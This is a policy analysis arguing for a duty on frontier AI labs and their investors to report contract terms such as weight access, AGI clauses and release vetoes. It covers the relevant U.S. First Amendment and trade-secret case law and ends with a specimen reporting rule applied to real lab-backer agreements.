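A lab's safety promises are hard to judge without knowing what it has promised its backers. Suppose a lab announces that it will keep a new model private until it can protect the weights better. That is less reassuring if a backer already has a copy or can press for a release. If the lab's copy and the backer's copy each have a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. An inspector who knew only about the lab's copy would estimate about half the true risk.

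Public sources show that two companies have a deal more reliably than they show what rights it creates. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) documents more than 37,000 ties in the AI industry, including investments, partnerships, lawsuits and data licences. One entry records that Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. It omits Amazon's licence to use Anthropic's models, which became public through a British merger review.

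Securities law does not fill this gap, because it requires disclosure of terms based on their importance to investors. As a lab grows, each of its contracts becomes less material, while its models probably become more capable. The lab could therefore become less likely to disclose a right to use an unreleased model in its filings as that right becomes more important for safety.

Private terms can also change without notice. If the profit-based definition of AGI that leaked in December 2024 is genuine, anyone who relied on OpenAI's published definition was wrong about when Microsoft's rights would end.

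Reporting helps only if someone can use the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress. Drug makers, for example, kept paying competitors to delay generics while the FTC read their contracts. The case for reporting is strongest for terms that an official could already act on. California's Attorney General could compare a lab's published safety framework with a backer's licence and sue if the framework was misleading. The case is weaker for revenue targets, because no safety authority can change how a backer funds a lab.

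### Who has proposed something similar

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed a specific duty to report contracts between labs and backers. Most reporting proposals concern a lab's models and safety procedures.

The nearest proposal deals with models that labs use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) identifies what labs should disclose about these models under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Labs could publish some of this information and put the rest in the confidential reports that newer AI laws require. A backer's access to an internal model would fit under usage, and its say over the model's release would fit under governance.

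The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the FTC to set disclosure rules for the largest models, working with the Commerce Department and other agencies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the bill's supporters include the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the entertainment union SAG-AFTRA. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a model would qualify if it posed significant risks to security, civil rights or public health, had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10^26 operations to train. Companies would have to publish information about these models, including an overview of training data and governance. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

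Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The agency would not learn from that access alone which other companies had the same model.

In 2025, Anthropic proposed minimum rules that would require large labs to publish their safety frameworks, make a senior officer responsible for compliance, and explain how employees could raise concerns without retaliation. An employee might use such a process to report a worrying contract, but only if they knew about it.

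### Trade secrets and competitors

Labs and backers would object that their contracts contain valuable secrets. If Amazon knew what Google charged Anthropic for computing, it could adjust its own offer. Suppliers might also use each other's published prices to avoid competing too hard. But a safety authority rarely needs prices, so a rule could let companies black them out.

Some terms are both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. For example, a revenue target shows how fast a backer expects a lab to grow and how much revenue the lab could lose in a pause before its funding was at risk. A confidential filing would mostly resolve the conflict between commercial secrecy and safety reporting, provided the law also exempted it from freedom of information requests.

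Publishing even a brief summary could affect negotiations. If one backer's early access became public, others might demand the same, which would spread the practice that worried officials. A lab could also use published summaries to refuse such demands by showing that its competitors had not given early access. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

### Security

A public list of who holds model weights and where, or of the data centres a lab depends on, would help thieves choose a target. The California report argues that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, but it makes this point about reporting flaws so that developers can fix them, whereas publishing a building's address would not make the building safer.

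The public could learn that a backer has a right to the weights without learning where it keeps them. Naming Microsoft would add little risk, since OpenAI has already announced Microsoft's rights to its models. Naming a small backer with weak security could be more dangerous, so officials would need the power to delay publication. The authority's own files would also be a target, which is a good reason not to collect locations or security details it doesn't plan to use.

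### Cost and investment

A lab already has its contracts, and the California report notes that companies already produce, for their own use, much of the information that transparency rules require. A filing would still need careful legal work. If that took 200 hours at $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $200,000, or 0.004% of the $5 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic in April 2026. The same bill could burden a start-up, so a rule would need size thresholds.

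The larger worry is that backers would invest less if officials could read their terms. Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against this, since Google and Broadcom bought shares within weeks of Anthropic publishing its financing agreements with them. But Anthropic had redacted those agreements, and both companies already had a lot of money at stake, so a new backer might be more cautious.

A waiting period could harm a lab that is short of computing power more than the paperwork would. Companies could instead file after signing, as drug makers do, but officials might then learn of a transfer of model weights too late to ask for better protection.

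### Vague definitions and avoidance

A duty to report every "safety-relevant" term would be too vague, because the phrase could be read to cover almost any payment. Cautious companies would report everything, while others would report very little. A rule would work better if it listed specific rights, such as the right to obtain a model's weights or to delay a release.

A rule that lists specific reportable terms is easier to avoid. A lab that had to report giving its backer a right to model weights might instead share detailed research methods, or let the backer's engineers work inside its own teams. Drug makers also switched to more complicated terms, which the FTC noticed because it received whole agreements. An AI rule could similarly require both parties to file the full wording of each relevant term, including side letters and oral promises.

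No rule about contracts would cover all of a backer's influence. Satya Nadella's objections to possible OpenAI directors affected the choice of board, although he had no contractual right to reject candidates. An authority could ask companies to report informal pressure too, but such pressure would be hard to define, and companies could easily deny it.

### When a backer's access makes a model safer

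Some access is harmless, and some adds oversight, as Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI may have done. Reporting could reduce safety if it made labs less willing to let outsiders test their models.

This is a good argument against banning a backer's access, but a weaker one against reporting it. Filing a term would not imply that it is harmful, and a lab could use the filing to show that another company had checked its work. Officials would also need the wording to tell whether the backer could only warn the lab or could use the model for its own purposes. A rule could exempt testing that leaves the backer with no copy of the model and no right to build products from it.

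### Can the government compel companies to speak?

In the United States, a reporting rule would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply three levels of scrutiny to compelled disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding, but still requires a closer fit between the law and its purpose than ordinary regulation does. The most lenient test requires little more than that the rule be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose.

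The most useful recent case is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, which concerns an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price increases. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the law by two votes to one in August 2025. In the majority opinion, Koh (2025) distinguished laws that require companies to report to a government agency from laws that make them speak directly to the public. Tax returns and securities filings are examples of reports to an agency.

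The distinction is a reason for an authority to publish the information instead of making the lab do so. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money went to charity. But the Court suggested that the state could require fundraisers to file financial reports and publish them itself.

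Keeping reports confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess possible harm to children in confidential reports. It did the same in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) for required reports on how social media companies defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In Koh's view, the court reached both results because the companies had to give opinions on contested political subjects.

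An AI rule should therefore require labs to report facts, such as whether a backer can obtain the weights, rather than opinions, such as whether the backer's influence endangers the public. Even Carlos Bea, the dissenting judge in the Oregon case, thought the state could probably require drug makers to report figures such as sales revenue and past prices. He objected to making them explain their pricing strategies.

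Factual questions about unreleased models still carry a legal risk. The Oregon reports concerned drugs already on sale, and the majority treated them as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. A statement about who can run an unreleased model does not describe anything customers can buy, so it might not count as commercial speech. The drug makers wanted strict scrutiny for every compelled report that was not commercial speech. Koh preferred to reserve it for reports that demand political or ideological statements, but the panel did not have to choose. If a court took the drug makers' side, a rule about unreleased models could be harder to defend than one about products on the market.

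The Ninth Circuit also distinguished between types of disclosure on 9 November 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment: reporting emissions from suppliers and customers, and publishing reports on climate-related financial risk. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. Companies still had to file their first emissions reports the next day (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

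By analogy, requiring a lab to report a contract it signed looks legally safer than requiring it to discuss how its backers might affect future risks. The analogy is loose because the ruling was preliminary and emissions are easier to measure than contractual influence.

### The challenge to California's training data law

The same court is now considering a challenge to California's AB 2013, a transparency law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face", but on 29 December 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to block it. The company argues that the law compels speech, destroys trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague.

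The trial court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the law while the case continued, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SpaceXAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had not published a decision ten days after the hearing.

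Transformer warns that a broad ruling for SpaceXAI could threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, expects the state to win. The level of scrutiny would still matter, because if the appeals court upheld AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny, companies could still delay other laws by suing. A new duty to report contracts would be an obvious target.

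### When does disclosure take a trade secret?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a trade secret can be property. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), pesticide makers had given data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that whether disclosing the data was a taking depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted it.

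- Before 1972, the pesticide law did not address confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect the agency to keep its data secret.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret. Disclosing data from those years could be a taking.
- After 1978, the law openly allowed the agency to disclose health, safety and environmental data. A company that submitted data on those terms in order to sell its pesticide could not complain of a taking.

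Before any company files, an AI reporting law should state exactly what officials will publish. Labs might reply that they signed their existing contracts expecting secrecy. *Monsanto* gives the government a partial answer, since the Court looked at the law in force when the company submitted its data, but a rule limited to new contracts would be legally safer.

A court might also find a lab's expectation of privacy more reasonable than a drug maker's, at least for contracts signed before 2026. In the Oregon case, Koh relied partly on the drug industry's long history of regulation, which should have made companies expect more disclosure, whereas frontier AI laws are only about a year old.

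Both recent challenges failed partly because they were too general. The drug makers challenged every possible publication of a trade secret under the Oregon law, so they lost once the court could think of one publication that would be lawful. In the xAI case, the trial judge accepted that details of training datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but criticised the company's "generalized, abstract pleading", as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A lab that identified a specific trade secret in a specific contract would have a better chance.

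The Supreme Court could change these rules. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, has asked it to reverse the Oregon decision, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's ruling prevents companies in regulated industries from ever claiming that publication took their trade secrets (PhRMA, 2026). SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists the petition as pending, with questions about both compelled speech and trade secrets. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the Court asked the federal government in June 2026 whether it should hear the case.

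Oregon's experience also shows how trade-secret claims can keep much of the information out of a public register. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at over 10,500 by the end of 2023. Oregon can publish a claimed secret when the public interest requires it, but had never done so by the time of the ruling. A lawyer for the state told the trial court that the lawsuit might have influenced this. An AI law could reduce the problem by limiting its public summary to a few basic facts that companies could not easily claim as secrets.

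### Four options

Legislators could add no new duty, widen securities disclosure, require a confidential filing to a safety authority, or combine that filing with a public summary.

| Option | Would it cover private labs? | Would safety officials see the full term? | Would the public know it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | Only through requests, leaks and lawsuits | Only if they asked | Sometimes |
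| Wider securities disclosure | Only through listed backers | Not if companies redacted it | Usually |
| Confidential filing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidential filing and public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes, in outline |

Adding no new reporting duty would cost nothing and avoid a constitutional fight, and it would be reasonable if officials used the powers they already have. The EU's AI Office can demand the information it needs to check compliance, and New York's new office may be able to require more reporting under existing law. Both powers would work better if officials already knew which contracts to ask about.

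The SEC could require public companies to disclose any right to an unreleased model, whether or not it was material to investors. This would reach some private labs indirectly, since Microsoft, for example, would have to describe its rights to OpenAI's models. The SEC would also have to change its redaction rule, or a company could disclose a contract but black out the terms that mattered for safety. Both changes would conflict with the SEC's recent proposals, which mostly aim to reduce disclosure.

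A confidential filing would give officials the exact wording with less risk to trade secrets. The best recipient would be an authority that already receives a lab's safety reports, because it could compare the reports with the contract. In California that is the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it is the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The FTC has more experience with commercial contracts, but it would review them mainly for harm to competition and consumers.

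The main weakness of a wholly confidential system is that outsiders could not tell whether officials were using the filings. The California report favours public transparency because it lets journalists, researchers and campaign groups help hold companies to account. A short public summary would let them ask why a backer had early access, or notice that a lab's safety framework did not mention that access. Prices and technical thresholds would have to stay confidential, so the summary would be of little use for checking those.

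### A specimen rule

The draft below illustrates a confidential filing with a public summary. A real law would also need penalties, fuller definitions and a way to appeal.

1. A lab must file if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A backer must file if it has promised such a lab at least $1 billion in money or computing.
2. Each must report any term between them, written or oral, that:
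   - (a) lets the backer run, copy or study an unreleased model, or obtain any model's weights;
   - (b) changes anyone's rights or payments when AI reaches a level of capability, however the contract defines that level;
   - (c) lets the backer require, approve or delay a model's release or withdrawal, or otherwise restricts when or where the lab may release it; or
   - (d) lets the backer withhold at least $1 billion if the lab misses a sales target, or stop supplying computing on less than six months' notice without a breach by the lab.
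3. Paragraph 2(a) does not cover storing weights for the lab with no right to use them, or safety testing that leaves the backer with no copy.
4. The filing must name the parties, give the term's start and end dates, and include its full text and any definitions it uses. Companies may black out prices and must leave out the locations of weights and chips.
5. Companies must file within 10 business days of agreeing, changing or ending a term, and again when the backer first uses a right under 2(a). They have 90 days to file older terms after the rule first applies to them.
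6. The filing goes to the authority that receives the lab's safety reports. The authority must keep it confidential, but may share it with other safety authorities that will do the same.
7. Within 30 days, the authority must publish the parties' names, the relevant part of paragraph 2, and the dates on which the term begins, changes and ends. It may wait up to six months if publication would create a specific security risk.

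The revenue and computing thresholds follow California's SB 53, so most covered labs would already know whether they met them. The $1 billion figures and the six-month notice period are arbitrary, and a legislature would need evidence to set them properly.

### The rule applied to three contracts

The AGI clause in the Microsoft-OpenAI agreements would fall under 2(b). OpenAI was too small in 2019 to meet either threshold, but it would have had to file the original definition, or its replacement, within 90 days of meeting both. The reported 2023 definition measured AGI by profit, so without the words "however the contract defines that level", the companies could have argued that the clause was an ordinary financial term.

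Officials would also have known what remained of the clause after April 2026, including whether the expert panel still had a role. The public summary would have given the date of each later change but not the definition, so readers would have known to ask about the clause without being able to judge it.

Anthropic's agreement with Google would fall under 2(d), because Google can defer about $10 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The public summary would contain almost nothing that isn't already in Anthropic's prospectus, but officials would see the targets that Anthropic blacked out. They could then estimate how long a pause could last before it put the money at risk.

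Suppose a lab expects steady revenue of $100 billion over a year, and a funding term sets a target of $80 billion. The lab can lose 20% of its sales and still meet the target. If a pause reduces sales by a fraction *c* for *m* months, the lab misses the target when *c* × *m*/12 is greater than 0.20. If sales stopped completely, the lab would miss the target if the pause lasted more than 2.4 months. If it held back one model at a cost of 10% of sales, it would meet the target even if the pause lasted all year. With the real figures, an authority could tell whether the funding term discouraged short delays or only long shutdowns.

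The rule would not cover a plain cloud contract, even one that could make a long pause very expensive. A lab could promise to spend $50 billion over five years and pay any shortfall, yet have nothing to file if the supplier got no rights to its models and could leave only after a serious breach. Legislators could also ask each lab to report annually the minimum it owes all suppliers over the next 12 months. That would add little to what Anthropic already publishes about its commitments, but it would reveal more about a private lab such as OpenAI.

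The exemption for storage would leave another gap, because thieves could steal a lab's weights from a cloud company that stores them but has no right to use them. Security rules, such as the EU code's register of where labs store unreleased weights, are better suited to that problem. But if the cloud contract also required the lab to offer each new model on the company's cloud no later than anywhere else, the lab and the company would have to report that promise under 2(c).
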